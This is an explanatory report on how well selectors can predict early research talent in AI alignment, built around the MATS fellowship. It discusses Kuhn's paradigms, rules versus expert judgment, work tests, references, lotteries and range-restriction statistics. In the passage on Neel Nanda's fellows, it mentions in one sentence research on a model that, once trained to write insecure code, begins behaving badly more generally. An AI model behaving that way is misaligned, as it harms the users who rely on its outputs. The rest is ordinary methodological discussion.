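# How well early research talent can be identified in fields without agreed standards, such as AI alignment

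## What it means to predict research talent, and why alignment is a hard case

Identifying early research talent means judging which people at the start of their careers will become good researchers. Graduate schools, funders and laboratories all do this, usually with a few documents and a few hours per applicant. Most of the evidence on how accurate these judgments are comes from occupations and sciences whose members broadly agree on what good work looks like. There is much less agreement in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid catastrophic harm, and the field has a great many applicants.

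MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that places early-career researchers with mentors in alignment, security and governance for about three months. For summer 2026, it had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, or one for every eighteen applicants (MATS, 2026). The fellows were to join 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*), so selection consisted of many small choices by people with different interests. The applicants differ at least as much as the mentors. MATS mentions undergraduates, recent PhDs, senior engineers and policymakers changing fields in its advice to applicants, and a thin publication list means something different for each of these groups.

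Applicants to MATS first filled in a form, which MATS (2026) told them takes most people one to two hours. A first screen graded by a language model cut the pool. A model then scored the remaining applicants against rubrics, which on the empirical track covered research skills, technical execution and soft skills. About 600 people went on to apply to particular streams, each of which is a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. MATS compares this step to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, applicants also faced reference checks, coding tests, interviews and work tests, which are tasks that take some hours and imitate the job. Referees answered MATS's own questions on a form instead of writing letters. Each stream ranked its applicants, then MATS made its offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

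### How to measure a forecast

Every step in that process yields a predictor, which is anything a selector knows about an applicant when choosing, such as a test score, a reference or a trial project. The criterion is the later outcome the selector wants to forecast, such as a mentor's rating, publications or influence on the field. Validity is the correlation between predictor and criterion, and it runs from 0 for a useless predictor to 1 for a perfect one.

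When the outcome is yes or no, analysts often report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. This is the chance that a randomly drawn success scored higher on the predictor than a randomly drawn non-success, so guessing gives 0.5. The composite score that MATS computed from its applications had an AUC of 0.82 for whether at least one stream would rank the applicant. That is high, but being ranked is itself a selection decision, and a score can predict whom selectors will favor without predicting how well those people will do research.

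Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same person, or different judges of the same work, agree. It limits how high validity can be. If two mentors rate the same fellows and their ratings correlate at only 0.5, even a perfect measure of what the ratings share would correlate at about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with either mentor's ratings, because the rest of the variation is that mentor's own noise. Low validity can therefore result from a poor predictor, an unreliable criterion, or both.

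To see what a validity of 0.3 or 0.5 does for a selector in practice, suppose 2,000 people apply for 100 places, a pool slightly smaller than MATS's, and the places go to the top 5% on the predictor. Suppose also that the predictor and criterion both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are measured in standard deviations. About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

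| Validity | Average of those chosen, in standard deviations above the applicant mean on the criterion | Of the 100 truly best applicants, number chosen | Rough AUC for telling the best 5% from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 24 | 0.8 |
| 1 (perfect forecast) | 2.06 | 100 | 1 |

The averages come from multiplying the chosen group's lead on the predictor by the validity, which is the fraction of that lead that carries over to the criterion. People in the top 5% of a bell curve average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so at a validity of 0.3 the chosen group leads on the criterion by 0.3 × 2.06, or 0.62 standard deviations, and at 0.5 it leads by 1.03. Both are large gains over a lottery, placing the average chosen person at about the 73rd percentile of all applicants in the first case and the 85th in the second.

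Selection looks much worse when judged by how many of the top people it catches. The true top 5% are at least 1.64 standard deviations above the mean on the criterion. At a validity of 0.3, a typical chosen applicant has an expected position 0.62 standard deviations above the mean, and actual positions vary around that with a standard deviation of about 0.95 (the square root of 1 − 0.3²). To reach 1.64, the applicant must exceed the expected position by about 1.08 times that 0.95, which happens roughly 14% of the time. At a validity of 0.5, the expected position is 1.03, the standard deviation around it falls to 0.87, and the chance rises to 24%. Because there are 100 places and 100 applicants in the true top 5%, a validity of 0.3 means that about 86 of those chosen are outside the top 5% and about 86 of the best applicants are rejected.

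So the same process can be well worth running and still miss most of the best people. A programme that wants a solid cohort should look mainly at the average quality of the people it selects. One that believes a few exceptional researchers will do most of the good should worry about the exceptional people it misses, especially if research output is more concentrated in a few people than a bell curve would suggest.

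### Fields without a paradigm

All of this assumes that somebody can score the criterion. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described fields in which nobody could do so in a way that was generally accepted. In *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used the word "paradigm" for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for its further practice, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Benjamin Franklin's work on electricity. The achievement must be striking enough to draw lasting followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. Newcomers learn the field from the same models, so they rarely disagree later about fundamentals. Kuhn called research based on such an achievement "normal science".

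Optics before Newton had no generally accepted theory of light. Some writers thought light was particles given off by bodies, others a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others an interaction between the medium and something the eye emits. Each school concentrated on the phenomena its own theory explained best. Every author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and wrote to address rival schools as much as to describe nature. Kuhn considered these writers scientists and said Newton drew on their findings, but he thought the net result of their activity was "something less than science".

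The study of electricity in the early eighteenth century shows how such a period can end. One group of experimenters considered attraction and friction fundamental and put off studying conduction. Another considered repulsion equally fundamental. Others thought of electricity as a fluid, which accounted well for conduction but poorly for many known cases of attraction and repulsion. This idea led several of them to try to bottle the fluid, and the result was the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge that at least two investigators developed independently in the early 1740s. Franklin's success in explaining the jar did more than anything else to win electricians over to his theory, although the theory still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. If a committee of electricians had awarded fellowships in 1740, most of its members would have had respectable reasons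 to rate the fluid theorists poorly.

Kuhn (1962) argued that scientists learning a paradigm acquire theory, methods and standards together, "usually in an inextricable mixture", and that two schools which disagree about what counts as a problem or a solution will talk past each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a model achievement, or exemplar, suggests new puzzles, suggests ways to solve them, and is the standard by which scientists measure the quality of a proposed solution. The last of these functions matters most for choosing researchers.

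Much of the standard is tacit. Kuhn argued in his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that students learn to recognise one problem as similar to another by working through examples, and that no set of rules fully replaces this practice. A physics supervisor can therefore judge a student's work well by comparing it with examples that every physicist knows, without being able to write the rule down. Even with shared examples, physicists never agree completely. Einstein found an inconsistency in the old quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected ordinary work to resolve it.

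### Whether alignment is such a field

Many alignment researchers call their field preparadigmatic, meaning that its members have no shared set of problems, methods and model achievements by which to judge work. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, argued this in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), quoting Kuhn on optics. He describes alignment as largely a problem that has not happened yet, about technology that does not exist yet, and writes that "we don't even have the right frames for thinking about the problems". On this view, finding those frames is a central part of the job, and the field needs people who are not committed to its senior researchers' strategies.

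That makes selection awkward, because senior researchers write the references and make the choices. Wentworth also passed on a fund manager's rough model of how people got alignment grants at the time: through a clear and well-reasoned application (which was rare), public writing that showed the same understanding, or a reference from someone the fund's managers already trusted. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* describes the most important problems as "illegible", which makes the people who work on them less likely to get funding, positions and mentors. If that is right, an orderly selection process could filter out the people it should admit. But this is an argument about incentives, and it includes no count of good researchers who were turned away.

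Wentworth wrote before ChatGPT. Researchers have since had capable models to experiment on, and the main objection to calling alignment preparadigmatic rests on such experiments. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay on automating alignment research, sorted research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work only by whether a number went up, and normal science by whether the result is interesting, the hypothesis fits the data, and the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, they can't rely mainly on experiment or proof and have to rely on "just thinking about it", as they do in philosophy. Carlsmith classed a lot of alignment research as normal science and was optimistic about evaluating it for that reason. Some alignment research is conceptual, and Carlsmith thought humanity had a much weaker record of reaching consensus on that kind of work.

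Lee Sharkey went further in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), arguing that one branch of the field, mechanistic interpretability, never lacked a paradigm. This branch tries to work out what goes on inside a neural network, and Sharkey argued that it inherited nearly everything from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the older study of mind and brain through networks of simple units). Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that activate an artificial neuron most strongly, as Hubel and Wiesel did with real neurons in 1959. They disable parts of a network and watch what changes, much as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain. In both fields, showing that a particular neuron takes part in an interesting representation counts as a contribution. Sharkey conceded that interpretability could fairly count as preparadigmatic if it is treated as a branch of machine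 learning instead.

Carlsmith's division is more useful to a selector because it lets the answer vary with the work. A mentor who runs experiments on language models can compare an applicant's project with a fair number of known good ones. A mentor in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and when people could justifiably trust them, has far less to compare with. In the stream descriptions that MATS published for summer 2026, the requirements differ so much that an ideal applicant for one stream could be a poor one for another. The agent-foundations stream treats fit as roughly the product of philosophical and mathematical skill, so a serious lack of either lowers overall fit. Arthur Conmy, who leads an interpretability stream, puts great weight on executing projects fast, and finds it easier to steer someone's choice of next step than to teach speed from scratch.

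### What this does to selection

To the extent that the label fits, it makes selection harder because there is no agreed criterion, there are few past successes to learn from, and what counts as good research keeps changing.

A test's validity is always relative to some criterion. If two schools of alignment research rate the same fellows differently, a test could have a validity of 0.5 for one school's ratings and zero for the other's, and statistics could not settle which school had judged well. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms*, an online discussion among people interested in alignment, asked how people come to agree that someone is a good researcher, and how far alignment researchers do agree. The problem arises even in interpretability, the branch with the best claim to inherited standards, where a fellow could do well by one standard and badly by another. *The pragmatic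 interpretability trap* criticizes a proposal to measure progress in interpretability by results on safety-relevant tasks, and objects to having two "scoreboards" for the same work, one for whether it helps people understand a model and one for whether it helps them change what the model does.

Without a criterion, a selector reading an application is much like Kuhn's early fact-gatherers, to whom all facts seemed about equally relevant. Early writers on electricity almost never recorded that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after being drawn to it, because the effect looked mechanical to them. An application form can just as easily leave out the detail that matters.

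There are few past cases to learn from. By January 2026, MATS had supported just over 500 researchers since late 2021. If success means reaching the top 5% of them, that is about 25 people, spread over several cohorts and many kinds of work. With so few cases, chance makes estimates imprecise. Suppose a programme follows up 100 fellows and finds that a test correlated at 0.3 with their later ratings. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, or from nearly useless to very good. The programme also sees outcomes only for the people it admitted, who vary less than the full pool of applicants, and this lowers the correlation. Experienced judges are scarce too. Carlsmith noted, when discussing how to train AI systems to do alignment research, that the field is young and has few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. Selection committees face the same shortage.

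Selectors also wait a long time to learn whether they chose well, and the field's standards can change in the meantime. In its *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic's alignment team points out that any future world in which its research matters "will have been radically transformed by AI development". Someone who applied to MATS in January 2026 could, with a twelve-month extension, still be a fellow in September 2027, and the career the selector hoped to predict would only then be starting. In Sharkey's history of interpretability, showing that a network contained any interesting structure was a legitimate contribution for most of the 2010s. From 2022 attention moved to sparse dictionary learning, which breaks a network's activity into many simpler components, and by 2025 Sharkey thought that approach was in crisis too. A predictor that worked for the 2022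 cohort might have picked out people who were good at a kind of project that mentors no longer want. General abilities such as mathematical skill probably stay useful longer than familiarity with one method, but with so few past cohorts to study, that is still mostly a guess.

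## Four views on how to choose early researchers

Selectors disagree about methods at least as much as about candidates. Psychologists who study hiring want to measure applicants and combine the measurements by a fixed rule. Some research mentors would rather watch applicants do research for a while. Many hiring managers put most trust in a colleague who has worked with the applicant. Some scientists think nobody can rank the plausible candidates, so selectors might as well draw lots among them. Hardly anyone uses only one of these methods, and MATS combines several, but the arguments for them conflict.

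### Measure and combine

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offenses, and counted those that experts considered favorable. Three prison psychiatrists, who could see the same facts, also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they gave no forecast in a sizable fraction of cases. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest comparison they know of between impressionistic and mechanical forecasts of behavior.

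Psychologists distinguish two ways of combining information to make a prediction. In clinical judgment, a person looks over the information and reaches a conclusion in their head. In mechanical prediction, a rule such as an equation or a tally turns the information into a forecast, and anyone who applies the rule gets the same answer. Both methods can use information from the same sources. Even an interviewer's impressions can be part of a rule if someone records them as a score.

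Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, made the general case for rules in a 1954 book, when about 20 studies had compared them with expert judgment. On a corrected count, the experts clearly did better in none of them. In one study, from 1943, college counselors predicted freshmen's grades from aptitude tests, school records, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation that used only one aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counselors did, and men's grades better.

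By 1996 Grove and Meehl had 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted one method as better only when the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as a correlation of 0.57 against 0.50. Rules did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties, although the experts had more information than the rule in most of the studies. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and experience and training made little difference. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage of rules at about 10% in the full report of the same analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). They also found that experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. Meehl had thought the matter settled well before that, writing when he had some 90 studies that "it is time to draw a practical conclusion"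 (quoted in Dawes, Faust and Meehl, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, 1993).

Most of this evidence comes from fields other than hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, pooled 25 samples of workers and students that included both mechanical and clinical forecasts.

| Criterion | Average validity of a rule | Average validity of expert judgment |
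|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Faculty evaluations, comprehensive exams and degree completion | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The rule has a large advantage over expert judgment in predicting job performance. It has almost no advantage in the last row, which is closest to what matters for a research fellowship, although the figure there for expert judgment comes from only 161 students.

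Kuncel and colleagues explain that experts who know the job forecast less accurately than formulas because they use the same facts inconsistently. They give past accomplishments more weight for one candidate and the interview more weight for the next. In the research that Kuncel and colleagues review, these adjustments add almost nothing to the accuracy of the forecast. Even a formula that uses a judge's own average weights forecasts better than the judge. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) tested random weights on three sets of hiring data covering 847 people. When they applied the same random weights to every candidate, they reliably beat the experts. Admissions committees also get little practice, since faculty members do the job only once a year, as Yarkoni points out in *what Paul Meehl might say about graduate school admissions*.

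Robyn Dawes tried the idea on real applicants to the psychology graduate programme at Oregon. Past data showed that a cutoff based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the applicants whom the admissions committee rejected, and none whom it accepted. Before relying on the cutoff, Dawes told colleagues that they would see only the applicants who passed it, then secretly included some who had failed it but had a particular strength. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of the planted applicants high enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes and colleagues explain that for each applicant below the cutoff with a special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one. This shows that the cutoff predicted the committee's decisions, but not that those decisions were right. In an earlier comparison, Dawes had found that grades alone predicted success in the programme better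 than the committee did.

Selectors in alignment may object that they have too few past fellows to fit a formula to, but Kuncel and colleagues answer that they don't need to fit one. They can set the weights from published research, or by averaging the opinions of several experts, and then apply those weights to every candidate. The weights don't have to be exact, because a weighted sum still works reasonably well unless a weight has the wrong sign. This approach suits a young field better than one might expect, but it assumes that people know whether each trait counts for or against a candidate. If mentors disagree about whether loyalty to an established research agenda is a strength or a weakness, selectors can't tell which sign to give it.

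Selectors often adjust the formula's results, hoping to combine the strengths of the formula and their own judgment. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings where researchers had tested this by 1993, people who adjusted the results did worse than the formula alone. *Valide und ethische Personalauswahlentscheidungen* (2025), a German article, accepts some loss of accuracy. Employers rarely use rules because rules take away decision makers' autonomy, so the article recommends letting decision makers help design the rule or adjust its results, which still leads to better choices than unaided judgment.

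*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a review of hiring methods by psychologists, ranks structured interviews first, with job knowledge tests and work samples also near the top. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers in the same way. All three methods sample the job itself, whereas a test of general ability or personality measures a sign of a trait that the job is supposed to need. According to the review, work samples and knowledge tests don't suit jobs whose skills people learn after they are hired, which is the case for much early research. Part of MATS's admissions process already samples the job. For its empirical track in 2026, half of an applicant's composite score came from research skills, 35% from technical execution and 15% from soft skills,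 according to MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*.

### Watch people do the work

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has mentored about 50 junior researchers and thinks selecting by CV misses too many good ones. Nanda's stream at MATS therefore relies heavily on a work task and has no interviews, according to a comment by Nanda quoted in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. Applicants pick an interpretability problem, spend about twelve hours on it and send in what they learned. The best applicants go on to a longer stage. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), an announcement on an academic mailing list, describes a five-week online exploration programme for about 32 people, some of whom then enter the full fellowship.

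The argument for selecting people by a short work task is that a CV mostly records opportunity. An undergraduate who has never met an interpretability researcher can't have published with one. Half a week's work on a real problem gives that person the same chance as a doctoral student to show clear writing, technical skill and scepticism about their own results. In one recent cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had done almost no interpretability before. By the middle of the programme, some of them had contributed to well-known work on why a model trained to write insecure code starts behaving badly in general. Selecting by publications would probably have missed them. Their success doesn't show how many equally good people the task missed, and Nanda admits that the results are very noisy.

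Nanda deliberately lets applicants choose the problem. Nanda uses "research taste" for the skills of choosing problems, designing experiments and knowing when to give up on a direction, and thinks people learn them slowly because feedback in research comes so late. A project that applicants had to think up themselves gives at least a little evidence of taste, which a coding test does not. Nanda also encourages applicants to use language models, since they would use them on the job, and tries to make the task worth doing even for those who fail.

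All this is close to the psychologists' advice to sample the job, but the scoring differs. A psychologist would give everyone the same task and mark it against a fixed key, which makes applicants easy to compare but doesn't let them choose the problem. Nanda sees which problem each applicant chooses, but then has to compare a dozen hours of work on one question with a dozen hours on a different one. This could easily reintroduce the inconsistent weighting that Kuncel and colleagues found in expert judges.

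A trial can also be much longer than a task. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, filled research analyst jobs through a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month trial, and it paid people for their time. Muehlhauser writes in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that it hired five of them. Open Philanthropy found the trial harder to run than it had hoped and decided not to run another that large in 2019. Shorter tests are easier to keep running. MATS told applicants to its Residency, a separate programme, that it planned to give those it shortlisted an interview or a paid work test in the first week of December 2026.

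### Trust those who can recognise it

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety. They relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves, or on a strong recommendation from someone who had and whose judgment they knew. They considered this far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. The results, which Teichman describes as a synthesis of impressions, show what employers trust. Nobody checked whether the people they hired this way did better than others.

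The interviewees' reason is that organisations have few senior people who can supervise, and each can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops. Even when there is plenty of money, a weak hire takes up supervision time that a better one could have had. Employers therefore look for people who need almost no supervision. It's hard to tell from a polished paper how much of the thinking a co-author or supervisor did, but somebody who sat through the project meetings knows.

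A reference is useful when the reader can compare it with what the same referee has written about other people and knows how those people turned out. Otherwise the praise is hard to interpret, because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Such comparisons are possible in a small field, where the same few mentors write many of the references and the same few employers read them. But good applicants are at a disadvantage if nobody in the field has heard of their supervisor.

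Kuhn's account of tacit standards gives this view some theoretical support. If no rubric can fully capture those standards, an experienced researcher's reaction may reflect what the rubric misses. The interviewees called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. MATS also relied on expert judgment to choose mentors for its winter 2024–25 programme. It based its choices partly on experts' opinions of the mentors' research directions, and sought those opinions from people with different perspectives on the field.

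Tyler Cowen, an economist, and Daniel Gross, a technology investor, defend a broader version in their book *Talent* (2022). They treat spotting gifted people as a skill that improves with practice. They like conversations that get candidates off their prepared answers, for instance by asking which browser tabs they have open. This is very different from a structured interview. But Cowen and Gross mostly want to find exceptional people, while the studies that favor rules mostly measure how well a method predicts performance across a whole group. A method that predicts well across a group could be bad at finding exceptional people, and vice versa.

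Selectors can trust referees and still use rules. Dawes and colleagues note that in the medical studies where doctors beat a formula, the doctors had examined the patients and the formula had not included the results. A mentor who has spent three months with a fellow is in a similar position to those doctors. Kuncel and colleagues themselves think people are good at collecting information and bad at combining it. So a selector could ask mentors to score separate qualities, then combine the scores with a formula. Employers in the MATS interviews asked for something like those scores. They wanted a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication, independence and other qualities.

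### Accept that it is largely unpredictable

Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, two microbiologists, have argued for years that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) should award research grants partly by lottery. Their 2014 op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* ran under a line that called winning a government grant "already a crapshoot", as Physics Today reported in *Wall Street Journal op-ed advocates lotteries to pick NIH research-grant recipients* (2014). They made their full case in 2016.

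When the NIH designed its review system, it could fund more than half of all applications, and reviewers mainly had to keep out the bad ones. By 2016 some of its institutes funded only about one in ten, so reviewers had to choose among many good applications. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argue that reviewers can weed out proposals that are infeasible or badly conceived but cannot rank the rest. A study of more than 130,000 NIH grants had found that projects with better review scores were more productive. But when Fang, Casadevall and a colleague looked only at grants that had scored in the best 20%, the scores predicted productivity barely better than chance.

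Their remedy keeps the reviewers and takes the ranking away from them:

1. Reviewers sort applications into those with merit and those without. If there is money for 10% of applications, perhaps the best 20 to 30% go into the pool.
2. A computer draws winners from the pool until the money runs out.
3. Applicants in the pool who lose can enter the next draw, four months later, without rewriting anything. Nobody may enter more than one application per draw, and newcomers could have a separate draw with better odds.

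Fang and Casadevall list ten advantages of a lottery and stress fairness most. When money is scarce, one hostile reviewer can get an application rejected, so each reviewer's prejudices and friendships matter more. Competition also makes applicants and reviewers cautious, which is bad for unusual ideas. Fang and Casadevall compare grant reviewers to fund managers, citing a study in which only 2 of 2,862 investment funds stayed in the top quarter for five straight years. They conclude that a funder who can't foresee the great discoveries should spread its money across many projects. A lottery would also be cheaper than having panels argue over rankings, and losing a draw hurts less than being told that one's work isn't good enough. New Zealand's Health Research Council was already choosing some of its grants by lottery.

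The loss from such a lottery depends on how accurate the ranking inside the pool is. In the earlier example of 2,000 applicants, 100 places and a predictor with a validity of 0.3, the top 100 average 0.62 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants on the criterion. If the selector draws the 100 at random from the top 200, the average falls to 0.53, and from the top 300 it falls to 0.47. These figures assume that the predictor works equally well at every level. If Fang and Casadevall are right that it stops working near the top, the lottery lowers the average by less, possibly not at all.

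Better reviewers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. A Mercatus Center summary of Valdivia, who builds on the two-stage lottery, describes research projects as a form of informed speculation, so experts can have legitimate reasons to disagree about them. Such disagreement should be more common in a field without a paradigm.

Fang and Casadevall write about choosing projects, mostly by scientists who already have laboratories, so their argument may not carry over fully to choosing people. They note that a scientist's earlier productivity correlates with later productivity. For early researchers, the natural counterpart of a lottery is to give many people a modest start and choose among them later, when there is more evidence. Nanda's exploration phase does roughly that. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, an internal analysis of past cohorts, reaches a conclusion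 about application scores much like Fang and Casadevall's, that selectors can at best identify the people unlikely to succeed.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

1. Are the measured validities real? Because selectors usually see outcomes only for the people they chose, a weak result may mean that a predictor is useless, or only that everyone measured was already good. Fang and Casadevall's finding about the best 20% of grants is open to both readings. Psychologists try to correct for the problem, but Sackett and colleagues argue that for decades they corrected too much.
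2. Does early success last? Watching people work, or asking those who have, shows how good they are now. A fellowship is betting on how good they will be in several years, possibly at different work. Most of the technical organisations in the MATS interviews wanted people who execute experiments quickly, yet expected those who open up new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.
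3. How long must a trial be? If a dozen hours reveal nearly as much as three months, programmes can test hundreds of people. If even three months are too short, as some of the interviewees thought, then neither work tests nor most fellowships show employers what they want to know.
4. Do judges agree with one another? A reference from a trusted colleague is worth little if an equally trusted colleague would have written the opposite. Where judges disagree mostly through inconsistency, averaging several of them helps, as Yu and Kuncel suggest. Where they disagree about what good research is, the average may describe nobody's idea of a good researcher.
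5. Does being chosen itself make people succeed? Fellows get mentors, money, contacts and a name on their CV, and any of these could produce the later success that seems to confirm the choice. Sociologists call the general pattern, in which those who already have prestige receive more rewards, the Matthew effect. Fellowships could measure this by drawing lots among plausible applicants and comparing winners with losers. Barnett (2016), in *Funding by lottery*, recommends lotteries to funders partly for this reason, though with small numbers it could take a decade or more before the comparison shows anything.

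## What ordinary hiring methods predict, and how range restriction blurs the answer

Selectors see results only for the people they chose, who vary less than the applicants did. Psychologists call this range restriction, and they have long had formulas to correct for its effect on the correlation between selection scores and later performance. Since 2022 they have argued about whether they misapplied those formulas for decades. The answer affects how well we should expect interviews, work samples and ability tests to predict performance.

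### How selection shrinks a correlation

Suppose 1,200 people apply to a fellowship, all of them take a test, and the 60 with the highest scores get in. If the test has a validity of 0.50 among the applicants, those who score one standard deviation higher later perform half a standard deviation better on average. The part of performance that the test can't predict has a standard deviation 0.87 times that of performance overall (the square root of 1 − 0.5²).

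Selecting on the test doesn't change either figure. Among the 60 fellows, performance still rises with test score at the same rate, and factors the test misses, such as motivation or luck, still cause as much variation in performance as before. But the fellows' scores vary much less. The top 5% of a bell curve have a standard deviation of only 0.37, since most of them are just above the cutoff. Differences in test scores therefore produce a spread of only 0.5 × 0.37, or 0.19, in performance, while the factors the test misses still produce a spread of 0.87. The total spread is 0.89 (the square root of 0.19² + 0.87²). The correlation is the spread due to test scores divided by the total spread, or 0.21.

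Even mild selection does much of this damage:

| Share of applicants admitted on the test | Standard deviation of scores among those admitted | Correlation among those admitted if the validity is 0.50 | Correlation among those admitted if the validity is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Top 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top 30% | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Top 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
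| Top 5% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The standard correction runs the same reasoning backwards. Psychologists know it as Thorndike's Case II, after a 1949 book on personnel selection:

R = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

- R is the validity among all applicants, which the selector wants to know.
- r is the correlation among the people admitted, which the selector can measure.
- U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of the admitted people's scores.

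In the example, U is 1/0.37, or about 2.7, and r is 0.21, so the formula gives back 0.50. The formula is accurate only if performance rises with the score in a straight line, with the same scatter at every level. Nobody can fully check this without seeing how the rejected applicants would have done. If a test separates weak applicants from competent ones but not competent ones from excellent ones, the corrected figure will be too low for the whole pool.

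The formula doesn't correct for small samples. With 60 fellows, the 95% confidence interval around 0.21 runs from −0.05 to 0.44, so an analyst would correctly report that the test had no statistically significant relationship with performance. The committee might then drop the test, even though selecting with it had raised the average fellow's performance a full standard deviation above the average applicant's. Correcting both ends of the interval removes the bias but gives a range from −0.12 to 0.80, which still tells the analyst very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the test works, the fellowship would need results for about 175 people admitted this way, compared with 29 admitted at random.

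### When people get in on two strengths

Few selectors rely on one test. Suppose a fellowship scores applicants on coding and on research ideas, adds the two scores, and admits the top 10%. Applicants who are mediocre at one get in only if they are excellent at the other. So even if the two scores are unrelated in the applicant pool, they correlate at about −0.7 among the fellows, although neither strength affects the other.

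The fellowship produced this correlation by selecting on the sum of the two scores. Taking the top 10% cuts the variance of the sum to 17% of its original value. The variance of the difference between the scores stays the same, because the fellowship didn't select on it. The correlation between the two strengths among fellows is therefore (0.17 − 1)/(0.17 + 1), or −0.71. A mentor who sees only fellows could easily conclude, wrongly, that good engineers in general tend not to have ideas.

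The same selection also makes each strength seem to matter less than it does. If both have a validity of 0.40 among applicants, each correlates with performance at only about 0.10 among fellows. The formula above raises that to just 0.13, because fellows' coding scores are still fairly spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.76.

Range restriction can even make a useful skill look harmful. Suppose that, among applicants, idea quality has a validity of 0.50 and coding skill 0.20. Among fellows, coding then correlates with performance at −0.13, because the better coders have weaker ideas on average. A committee that trusted this figure would start marking applicants down for a skill that helps them. A fellowship that finds a zero or negative correlation between coding scores and performance among its own fellows has to rule out range restriction before concluding that coding is useless or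 harmful.

Psychologists call range restriction direct when the employer selected people only on the test being studied, and indirect otherwise. Sackett and colleagues consider direct restriction exceedingly rare in hiring. One correction for indirect restriction requires the correlations between the test, the criterion and the actual basis for selection, which can't be calculated if the selectors relied partly on an impression that nobody wrote down. Another requires only the two standard deviations, but psychologists disagree about how well it works.

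Range restriction is harder to correct for when applicants are admitted in stages. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, point out that the traditional corrections assume selection in which a strength can make up for a weakness. They don't directly apply when applicants must clear one hurdle before they reach the next. MATS screens out some applicants before any stream looks at the rest, so a traditional correction alone couldn't recover the validity of its application scores from its fellows' results.

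### Correcting for noisy ratings

A second correction removes the effect of an unreliable criterion. Psychologists divide the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

corrected correlation = r / √(reliability of the criterion)

If two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at 0.60, correcting for noise in the ratings raises an observed correlation of 0.25 between test and ratings to 0.25/√0.60, or 0.32. Sackett and colleagues advise making this correction before the one for range restriction, since the reliability estimate usually comes from people who already have the job. The two corrections together give the operational validity, which is how well the test would predict an error-free measure of performance among applicants. It includes no correction for noise in the test itself, because the employer has to use the test as it is.

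The reliability has to come from two raters, because a single supervisor may give someone consistent marks for punctuality, skill and teamwork based on one overall impression, and a colleague might not agree. Two raters agree rather poorly. A 2022 meta-analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite put the average reliability at 0.46 for managers and 0.61 for other employees, and an older one found 0.48 for complex jobs and 0.60 for simple ones. Research is presumably closer to the complex end.

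A lower reliability estimate produces a larger correction. For example, Sackett and colleagues raised the estimated validity of assessment centers, which put candidates through a set of simulated work tasks, mostly for management jobs. The estimate rose from 0.29 to 0.33 when they switched to the reliability figure for managers, without any new data on the centers' predictive accuracy.

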